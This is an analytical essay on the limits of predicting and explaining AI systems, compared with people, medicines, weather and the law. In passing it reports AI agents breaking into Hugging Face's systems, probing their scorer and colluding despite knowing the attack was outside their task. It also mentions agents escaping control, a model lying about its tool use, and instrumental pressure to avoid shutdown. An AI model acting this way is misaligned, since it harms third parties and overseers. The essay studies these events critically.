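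OpenAI inferred the cause from what had changed in training and from the tendency of user feedback to favour agreeable answers. It presented this explanation as an early assessment of what "may have played a part". Users got more balanced answers after OpenAI restored the earlier version, which is good evidence that the update was responsible. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the role of any particular change is weak because restoring the earlier version removed all the changes at once. To separate the effects of just three changes, OpenAI would have to train eight versions of the model, one for every combination, and its account doesn't describe any such experiment.

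### What transcripts showed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI allowed two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought, and on messages the agents sent each other.

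To study motives, the investigators had AI tools label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools labeled 97 agents as interested in the program that would score their work, 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. On average, they assigned each agent between three and four motives. The tools classified learning about the scoring program as the main motive for about 60% of the agents.

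The transcripts also showed that the agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, though OpenAI wasn't using such a check. Someone who knew only how the scoring worked would have struggled to understand why the agents went to so much trouble. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain their behaviour. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

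An attack like this takes many steps, so we can expect much of the planning to appear in the written reasoning, as it did with METR's complex clues. But an agent's reason for preferring one plan to another may be simple enough that the agent doesn't write it down, like the professor's opinion in the hint experiment. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of what the agents were trying to do than of why they were willing to do it.

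The analysis has other weaknesses. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and parts of the record were missing or unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and it was also the model behind about 5% of the agents. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR could not question. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said that its own researchers had no access either. Questioning the model might have achieved little, because models' accounts of their own behavior are so unreliable, but the investigators also could not run counterfactual tests on it. They could not give it the same situation with a solvable task, or without messages from other agents, to see whether it would still join the attack.

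Such tests could have helped decide between competing explanations. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the METR report argues that the test itself was a significant cause, because an estimated 30–40% of its targets were impossible to attack in the permitted way. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that training might have taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations. Both explanations could be true, and the transcripts alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

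In July, METR had called for investigations into how training and deployment give rise to the motives behind such incidents, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the published reports mention no examination of the model's activations, so investigators had to rely mostly on what the agents wrote. Henry accepts that existing tools might not have explained such long and complicated behaviour, but nobody could try them without access to the model.

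## How well people's actions can be predicted and explained

A common reply to the worry that machine learning systems are black boxes is that people are too. Courts and employers can't read a person's decisions from their brain, so they rely on records and on what people say about themselves, much as METR's investigators did with OpenAI's agents.

### Predicting what will happen to a family

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a large test called the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, they also released six outcomes from when the child was 15,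 including school grades, eviction and whether the main carer had lost a job. The researchers tried to predict these outcomes for the other half.

The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. They scored them with this formula:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even 0.2 is a small improvement, with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. At 0.05, it was about 2.5% smaller.

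A simple formula with four inputs did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. Its inputs were the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and marital status when the child was born, and a measure of the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, from when the child was nine. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, so the choice of method seems to have mattered little.

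Predictions might have been better with the genetic and geographic data that the organisers withheld for privacy. The outcomes also depend on more than the family's own actions, since a parent can lose a job because a factory closes. The challenge is therefore better evidence about how well life outcomes can be predicted than about how well people's choices can be.

The result is still awkward for social scientists, who had published more than 750 articles using these data. Salganik and colleagues suggest that researchers may understand these lives less well than they thought, or may have learned true things that don't predict individual outcomes. For example, a researcher can accurately describe the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to predict any one person's wealth.

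### Groups, routines and norms

Groups are often much easier to predict than individuals. Suppose 10,000 families each have an independent 6% chance of eviction in a given year. Nobody can say which families will be evicted, but the total will be between about 550 and 650 in roughly 19 years out of 20. A recession would make this forecast unreliable because it raises the risk for many families at once.

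Individuals are also predictable when habit or a strong norm leaves them little to decide. A colleague who has caught the same train every weekday for years will probably catch it tomorrow, and nearly every driver will stop at a red light. People can prove predictions about themselves wrong, as Scriven's avoider does, but they rarely have a reason to try.

Giving reasons can make people more predictable too. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people who explain a decision often commit themselves to acting in line with it. A loan officer who tells one applicant that the bank requires two years of employment will find it awkward to refuse the next applicant, who has three years, for not having worked long enough.

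### A model trained on psychology experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, uses an experiment's instructions and a participant's choices so far to assign probabilities to the next choice.

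Centaur predicted choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to the critical commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory*. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports an accuracy of up to 64%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many options people had, because random guessing is right half the time with two options and less often with more.

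Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Science (2025) reported objections that it could recall far too many digits and produced superhuman reaction times. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether it needs to know what the task is. They took the four tasks on which it did best and altered the text in three ways:

| Text given to Centaur | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
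|---|---|
| No instructions | 4 of 4 |
| A false instruction always to answer "J" | 4 of 4 |
| Only the list of past choices | 2 of 4 |

They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate answers. Xie and Zhu raised a similar objection earlier in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*.

This is a good objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a weaker one to using it for prediction. Centaur's predictions were worse with every altered text than with the original, so it does use the instructions. The test with the false instruction is also weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because the text still included the participant's earlier choices. Those choices did not follow the false instruction, so a good forecaster would have expected the participant to keep ignoring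 it.

Centaur can also help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated the hypothesis that people chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In those cases, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was liked by a more reliable expert. The researchers then replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. This formula is simple enough for people to understand, and it fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

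### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often give wrong explanations for their own choices. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had influenced the choice, almost everyone denied it.

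In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word association task. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the average frequency of the target word rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

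Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behaviour with general theories about what plausibly causes such behaviour, as an outsider would. Blandfort and Pawar reached a similar conclusion about language models that try to predict themselves. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people can still be right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

The students may have been less wrong than they seem. If 10% would have given the target word anyway, the word pair made no difference for about half of the 20% who gave it. Their mother's choice of detergent may really have been the cause. Nisbett and Wilson also deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't tell us how often people are wrong in general. (The bias may have been small, because the researchers' own predictions about what would influence people were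 no better than the subjects' reports.)

Critics who reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and a colleague found clear evidence that people had some access to their mental processes. People forget and invent a lot when they describe their thinking afterwards, so researchers often ask them to think aloud during a task, which is closer to a model's chain of thought.

### Defending a choice they had not made

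*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individual false explanations. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice.

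People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 cases (13%). Counting the swaps they mentioned only later, they detected at most 26%. In about three quarters of cases, they accepted a face they had rejected, and most explained why they had chosen it. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. People did no better when the two faces were very different, so similarity between the faces doesn't explain the effect.

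The explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman, which can't have caused the choice. Others mentioned features that only the chosen face had, such as a smile when the woman in the wrong photograph was solemn, so the person still had some access to the real choice. Many were too general to classify either way.

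*Choice blindness in financial decision making* also found traces of the original choice. When people had not noticed a swap, 62% of their responses matched their initial preferences and 20% implied a significant change. Claude Opus 4.1 usually disowned the unrelated words Lindsey put into its replies, but an unrelated word is easier to notice than a swapped face.

### The double-standard argument

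*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) uses evidence of this kind to argue that we shouldn't demand more transparency of machines than of people. Officials who decide on loans or parole rely partly on hunches, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, even though the judge may not be able to explain it fully. We accept such decisions if the official gives sensible reasons, so we should accept a machine's decisions on the same terms. For example, an insurer's software might tell a driver that they would have paid less if they had driven less at night.

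Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation. They object to stricter demands, such as a British parliamentary committee's view that systems that substantially affect people's lives must be able to produce full explanations of their decisions. Psychologists have suggested that people make such demands partly because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions, as Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

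In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation can often justify a decision without describing the internal process, as long as it tracks the system's behaviour. Many explanations of models fail to meet even this standard, as SHAP and integrated gradients did in tests by Bilodeau and colleagues.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people are just as opaque as machines, but replies that their opacity is more stable, more uniform and safer. People share a common make-up, and we have long experience of how they go wrong. A bank knows that a loan officer might be tired, prejudiced or swayed by an applicant's clothes, and can take precautions. It doesn't have to worry that a pattern too faint to see will change the officer's decision, as such a pattern can change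 an image classifier's output. Hill may overstate how safe human decisions are, but familiar errors are easier to foresee and guard against.

We can also question people. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, suggest doing the same with AI systems by asking for reasons, changing assumptions and checking answers for consistency. They warn that a system could pass all these checks and still be deceptive. Peters also urges caution because systems that generate explanations don't commit themselves to acting on them. If a chatbot tells one customer that the bank requires two years of employment, that statement normally doesn't appear in its conversation with the next customer, so it can't influence the next decision.

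People can also lose their jobs or go to prison for bad decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that machines don't need such incentives to behave well because nothing can tempt them to behave badly. This now looks wrong for models trained with rewards. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how their work would be scored.

People's errors are also partly independent, while copies of a model repeat the same ones. Suppose each bank wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that five banks all refuse the same good applicant is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 10%. The figure for human loan officers is somewhere in between, because they share some prejudices. Zerilli and colleagues point out that a supreme court's rulings also affect millions,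 and argue that standards should depend on the stakes and not on who decides. That is a fair point about scale, but an applicant still can't get a second opinion when every bank uses the same model.

Other differences make machines easier to explain. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that we should ask more of machines partly because we can inspect and redesign them. They discuss the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people aboard a Boeing 737 Max. We could explain the crash the way we accept explanations from people, by saying that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to push its nose down. Engineers learn more from knowing that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which failed.

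That software was much easier to read than a large neural network, and tools for reading activations did not help forecasters in the CHIVE tests. But a bank can learn a lot about a model without reading its internals. It can repeat a counterfactual test, such as changing the postcode on an application, as often as it likes, whereas a loan officer would remember the application. Researchers could instead send matched applications to many officers, but this would measure the officers' average bias and would not explain why one officer refused a particular applicant.

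## Technologies and natural processes that are only partly understood

People relied on things they didn't fully understand long before machine learning. Doctors recommended aspirin for seventy years before anyone could say how it worked, and farmers have always planned around weather they could not foresee. These examples show how far people can predict things without explaining them, or explain them without predicting them. Courts have also gained experience in deciding who should pay when something unpredictable does harm.

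### Aspirin and anaesthetics

In 1763 the clergyman Edward Stone reported that an extract of willow had helped 50 patients with fever. Chemists later isolated the active substance and made a related compound, which went on sale as aspirin tablets in 1900. Households used it for pain, fever and inflammation for many years before anyone knew how it worked, as the review *Aspirin* recounts. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that contribute to all three. When Vane shared a Nobel Prize in 1982, Bengt Pernow called aspirin the most widely used medicine in the world in his *Award ceremony speech*.

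Learning how aspirin works improved predictions about its effects. Before the mechanism was known, the physician Lawrence Craven reported that aspirin might prevent blood clots in the heart and brain, and that it might cause bleeding, according to *Advances in Our Understanding of "Resistance" to Antiplatelet Agents*. But in the tests available in the late 1960s, aspirin seemed to have only a weak effect on clotting, according to *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin*. Researchers then found that it permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that form clots. Platelets can't replace the enzyme, so one small dose affects them for the rest of their lives, about ten days. This explains why a small daily tablet can prevent clots even though it is too weak to relieve much pain.

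General anaesthetics are even harder to explain. More than 300 million patients receive one every year, according to *Windows to Consciousness*. Anaesthetists can predict quite accurately what dose will make a patient unresponsive. Researchers first thought the drugs acted on fatty substances in nerve cells, and later that they acted on particular proteins. They now mostly study the drugs' effects on whole circuits of cells.

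The common anaesthetic propofol is unlikely to work only through the receptor for GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells, although specialists often describe that receptor as its one main target. Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are "GABAergic" Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, reviewed 310 laboratory studies and found that most anaesthetics affect several targets at similar concentrations. Propofol reached half of its maximum effect on the GABA receptor at 5.4 micromoles per litre, compared with 3.1 for one of the receptors that respond to nicotine and 4.2 for a channel called HCN1. Mice without HCN1 needed a 47% higher dose to become unconscious. However, results from cells in a dish can't show which target matters most in a brain.

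Anesthesia may be simpler to explain at the level of brain activity than at the level of molecules. Trafton's *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* describes a 2026 experiment at MIT in which researchers played tones to animals that had received propofol, ketamine or dexmedetomidine. The three drugs act on different molecules, but all of them made brain activity less stable in the same way. Nobody could tell from this measurement alone which drug an animal had received. The researchers are building a device that uses the measurement to adjust a patient's dose, although they still have to work out how each drug destabilizes brain activity.

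Even the outcome of anesthesia is hard to measure. A patient who doesn't respond may still be having experiences, and researchers need better ways to tell when this is happening in an individual (*Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, 2026).

### Predicting an average without a mechanism

Randomised trials let doctors rely on drugs whose workings they can't explain. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive the drug or a dummy pill, usually without telling patients or their doctors who gets which. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in causes of illness that nobody has discovered. If the trial is large and the groups' results differ clearly, the drug almost certainly caused the difference.

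*Aspirin: Pharmacology and Clinical Applications* reports that anti-clotting drugs reduce non-fatal heart attacks and strokes by 25–30% in people who already have heart or artery disease. Suppose 20,000 such patients take part in a trial, half on the drug and half on a placebo. Within a few years, 10% of the placebo group and 7.5% of the drug group have a heart attack, a difference of 2.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.8. A doctor who knows nothing about prostaglandins can now forecast that treating 1,000 similar patients will prevent about 25 heart attacks.

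But the doctor can't tell which 25 patients will benefit, even afterwards. About 925 of the 1,000 will have no heart attack, and about 900 would have had none without the drug. The average can also hide opposite effects, since the result would be the same if the drug prevented 40 heart attacks and caused 15. A side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 would probably not appear among the 10,000 who took the drug.

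The trial also cannot show what will happen to patients unlike those who took part, but knowing how the drug works helps predict this. Someone who knows that aspirin disables platelets can expect it to increase bleeding during an operation, even if no trial included surgical patients.

### Should accuracy come before explanation?

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine is right to value accuracy shown in careful tests above explanation, and should treat AI the same way. A system would need a model of the causes at work in the patient to justify a diagnosis in the way critics of black boxes want. For many diseases, doctors have no such model, or have one that may be wrong.

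In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these are a warning sign of sudden death after a heart attack. A large randomised trial then found that 7.7% of patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those given a placebo.

However, an accurate system is of no use if doctors ignore it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time on their own. If a black box is right 90% of the time but they follow it in only 60% of cases, chosen more or less at random, they will be right in 84% of cases. If an interpretable system is right 87% of the time and they follow it in 90% of cases, they will be right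 in about 86%. The reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on how doctors behave, and persuading them to trust the black box might do more good.

Explanations produced separately from a black box are more controversial. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate ones can make doctors and AI more accurate together. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues are more sceptical and stress that the opaque function still makes the decision. Researchers could settle this by London's own standard, using trials in which some doctors see the explanations and others don't. In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman finds a strong case against black boxes that act on their own in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

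In *Intellectual Debt*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2019) uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they accept answers that work without looking for the theory behind them. One of his examples is the wakefulness drug modafinil, whose mechanism is listed as unknown on its label. He compares intellectual debt to technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts, and he worries that nobody will go back and look for the missing explanations.

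Researchers eventually explained how aspirin works, although the date depends on what counts as an explanation. A copy of Zittrain's essay on The Living Library dates the explanation to 1995, not 1971. That may refer to the detailed structure of the enzyme that aspirin disables, which researchers published in 1995.

Intellectual debt is most dangerous when people combine things they can't explain. Testing 20 drugs one at a time takes 20 trials, but testing every pair takes 190, and testing every group of three takes 1,140. Someone who knows how the drugs work can guess which combinations to worry about, such as two drugs that both prevent clotting. A bank has the same problem if it connects a model that reads documents to one that detects fraud, because testing each model separately won't show how the fraud model responds to the document model's mistakes.

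Unexplained methods can also lead to new theory. *Regulating AI* (Wareham, Romasanta and colleagues, 2024) describes how physicists in the 1940s adopted *Monte Carlo simulation*, which runs a process many times with random numbers, to study how neutrons spread through plutonium. Theorists distrusted it because it produced numbers without the equations they were used to, but its results later suggested new theories. The case is only loosely parallel to AI, because nobody wrote the rules inside a language model the way physicists wrote the rules for each simulated neutron.

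### Weather, climate and earthquakes

Physicists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, but weather forecasts still fail after a week or two because small errors grow. In a pinball machine, according to AI Impacts, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a round bumper. An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre wide, and 5^12 is about 244 million, so an error of one atom's width grows to 2.4 centimetres in 12 bounces, enough that the ball could be on either side of the next bumper.

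Measuring the ball's position more precisely doesn't help much. Someone who knows it to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely would add only eight or nine.

In the atmosphere, even this slow progress may stop. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to them. Suppose an error in storms 500 kilometres across takes five days to spread to the whole weather map. An error in features half that size takes three days to spread to the storms, and each further halving of size adds a step 60% as long as the one before. However fine the measurements, errors would then reach the whole map within 5 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days. The usual estimate of this limit for the real atmosphere is about two weeks.

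Weather forecasters run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 35 of 50 runs, they can forecast a 70% chance of rain. They find out the next day whether it rained.

Some newer models learn from records of past weather instead of using the physical equations, and they are often more accurate than the traditional ones. The European weather centre began running one alongside its physical model in February 2025. It is less clear whether such models can forecast further ahead. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts by GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, so that the forecasts better matched the weather that followed. The average error ten days ahead fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

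Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the adjustments, so these were not real forecasts. Some of the improvement came from cancelling out GraphCast's faults. When they gave the adjusted conditions to another learned model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that very small errors grew more slowly in Pangu-Weather than they should, a fault that would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

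Long-run averages of the weather are much easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July 2040, but that July will almost certainly be warmer than the January before it, because the difference depends on the earth's tilt rather than on today's weather. Climate forecasts rely on outside conditions like this, including the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, and later measurements found both. Extending a curve of past temperatures could not have predicted this pattern. Scaling laws for language models are extended curves of this kind, so outside the range of their data they deserve less trust than calculations like Manabe and Wetherald's.

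Earthquakes are easier to explain than to predict. The plates of the earth's crust move a few centimetres a year. Friction holds the fault between two plates in place, and strain builds up until the fault slips. Seismologists can work out afterwards which part moved and how far, but they can't tell in advance when the fault will slip or whether a small slip will grow into a large one, which depends on conditions many kilometres underground.

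Parkfield, California, had an earthquake of about magnitude 6 every 22 years on average between 1857 and 1966. Government scientists in the 1980s therefore forecast another by 1993, but it came in 2004.

Seismologists can predict the rate of earthquakes better than they can predict individual ones. For every earthquake of magnitude 6, there are about ten of magnitude 5. The US Geological Survey estimated a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco area between 2014 and 2043. If the risk is constant, that is about 4% a year, or 0.08% a week. Engineers can use this estimate to set building standards, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to evacuate. Similarly, a developer who knows only that a chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations can estimate how many failures to expect, but not which conversations will fail.

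### What the law expects people to foresee

Courts have long had to decide who pays for harm that nobody predicted exactly. In British and American negligence law, careless people are usually liable only for the kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, though not necessarily in detail. In a British case from 1963, *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The employer was liable because anyone could have foreseen that a child might get burned by a lamp, even though nobody would have expected an explosion.

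Under *strict liability*, people are liable for some kinds of harm even if they weren't careless. If a tiger escapes and injures someone, its owner is liable however good the cage was. The owner can't predict when the tiger will attack, but chose to keep an animal that everybody knows is dangerous. Traditionally, a dog's owner was strictly liable only if they knew that particular dog was dangerous. In many countries, manufacturers are also strictly liable for defective products.

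In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 law article, Rane asks who can foresee harm from AI. Users cannot, because they expect a system that talks like a person to make mistakes like a person. For example, few would have expected a Claude model running a vending machine to stock it with tungsten cubes. The companies that build such systems can test them thoroughly but have little incentive to do so or to publish the results.

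An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a model will cause £10 million of harm, and tests costing £2 million would allow its maker to prevent half of it. If the company has to pay only for harm it knew about, it pays £7 million if it runs the tests and nothing if it doesn't. Under strict liability, it pays £7 million with the tests and £10 million without them. (Negligence law also asks what a company should have known, but then the victim may have to show what the missing tests would have revealed.)

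Rane proposes that courts presume both that AI behaves less predictably than people do and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing full studies of how its model behaves, having outsiders test it on realistic cases, and sharing the data and code. This seems sensible because it gives the companies best able to study these models a reason to do so.

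Some of Rane's factual claims are too strong. Rane says that the hardware makes variation in a model's outputs unavoidable, but Thinking Machines Lab removed it by fixing the order of the arithmetic. Rane also says that the makers of ChatGPT and Claude publish no tests of how their models could go wrong, but both companies publish such tests in their system cards. Even developers who look for problems can miss them, however. Neither Betley's team nor the safety researchers it surveyed had expected emergent misalignment.

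On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, so a court may soon have to consider what a developer should have foreseen. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but also states that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". These claims can both be true, because a developer can foresee a kind of harm without being able to predict its details. California argues that OpenAI knew the models were skilled at hacking and sometimes destructive or deceptive, and still tested them without the usual safeguards in an environment they could escape. It doesn't argue that OpenAI should have known which company its agents would attack.

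Almost any disaster looks foreseeable afterwards, but a court can check when warning signs appeared. The strongest part of the case may therefore be the allegation that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Only the incidents that came before the attack help show that it was foreseeable.

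No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on negligence, so it may not resolve how much a careful developer has to foresee.

### Duties to explain a decision

European law sometimes requires an explanation as well. Under the EU's data protection rules, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the software had used their personal data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but a description of how different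 data would have changed the result, known as a counterfactual explanation, might be. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions.

Critics think lawmakers expect too much from explanations. Wareham and colleagues doubt that developers can make large networks explainable in advance, and point out that only 2 of the 85 articles in the 2021 draft of the AI Act dealt with checks after release. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball expects that rules demanding perfect explanations will seem less sensible over time. He thinks neural networks may become very predictable without ever becoming fully explainable, much as nobody can fully explain a market economy. This criticism largely doesn't apply to the Court of Justice's standard, which covers only one person's result.

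Under new EU rules on defective products, a court can presume that a product is defective if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. The rules cover products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The maker can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

### Where the comparison fails

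A drug works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, and a storm doesn't change course because of a forecast. The expectations of patients and doctors can affect a trial's results, but researchers can keep them from knowing who received the drug. A language model, however, may detect from the prompt that it is being tested, and this is much harder to prevent.

Drugs and the physics of the atmosphere also stay the same for long enough to study. Aspirin tablets in 1971 contained the same substance as those sold in 1900, so Vane's explanation applied to all of them, and doctors can still learn from trials that ended decades ago. Forecasters have spent generations improving their methods on an atmosphere that obeys the same physical laws. But AI companies replace their models every few months. GPT-5.4 lied about its use of tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2, so even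 a perfect trial of the older model would have given the wrong rate for the newer one.

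## What the limits imply for predicting more advanced AI

Forecasting an AI system that is better than people at some task differs from forecasting a storm, because anyone who could predict the system's every move could do the task just as well. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a person with greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

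### Expecting a stronger player to win

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers were much weaker players. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, points out that if they had known exactly where Deep Blue would move, they could have played as well as it did by making the same moves. So they couldn't predict its every move, but they could still expect it to win. As a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result. This combination is called *Vingean uncertainty*.

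Our predictions of Deep Blue's individual moves don't explain why we are confident it will beat us. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and we give each a 5% chance, while a second program picks its moves at random using our probabilities. Our forecast of the next move is the same for both, but we expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat the random program, which will sooner or later give away its queen. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, we suspect we have missed something.

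We expect Deep Blue to win because of its past results. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose, and a spectator who barely knows the rules can use them to forecast a result. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead gives 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99.

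The same reasoning works outside chess only if three conditions hold, as they do for Deep Blue. We know Deep Blue's goal, because its programmers wrote the rules by which it compares positions. We can measure how well it achieves that goal. And chess is too rich for anyone to play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, people can work out the best moves, so even a perfect program will rarely surprise them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that every computer is part of a world much richer than the game. A program that found a way to send radio signals could, in principle, pay a bystander to distract its opponent.

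If we don't know an agent's goal, making it more capable can make a bad outcome more likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent has the goal its developer intended and a 10% chance that it has a harmful one. Raising the chance that it achieves its goal from 20% to 95% raises the chance of harm from 2% to 9.5%. The good outcome also becomes much more likely, but the result now depends almost entirely on which goal the agent has.

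Even then, we can predict some things, because many goals require the same means. Someone who found an alien machine could recognise its power cables without knowing what the machine was for. Similarly, agents with very different goals might all try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, a tendency called *instrumental convergence*. The agents in the Hugging Face attack took an interest in how their work would be scored, which fits this idea. But it is weak evidence, since most of them were copies of one model and probably also shared a goal.

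### Is a smarter system unpredictable in principle?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes the stronger claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person can exist.

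This rules out only someone who can predict every decision. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will capture a queen left undefended. Deep Blue took many of its opening moves from a prepared list, which its programmers could read.

The proof also doesn't account for time and tools. A reader of Arbital's article objects that someone could do Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who needed a minute for each would take about 380 years to reproduce one second of its work. But a developer can run a copy of a system on a second computer and read the copy's output without being smarter than the system.

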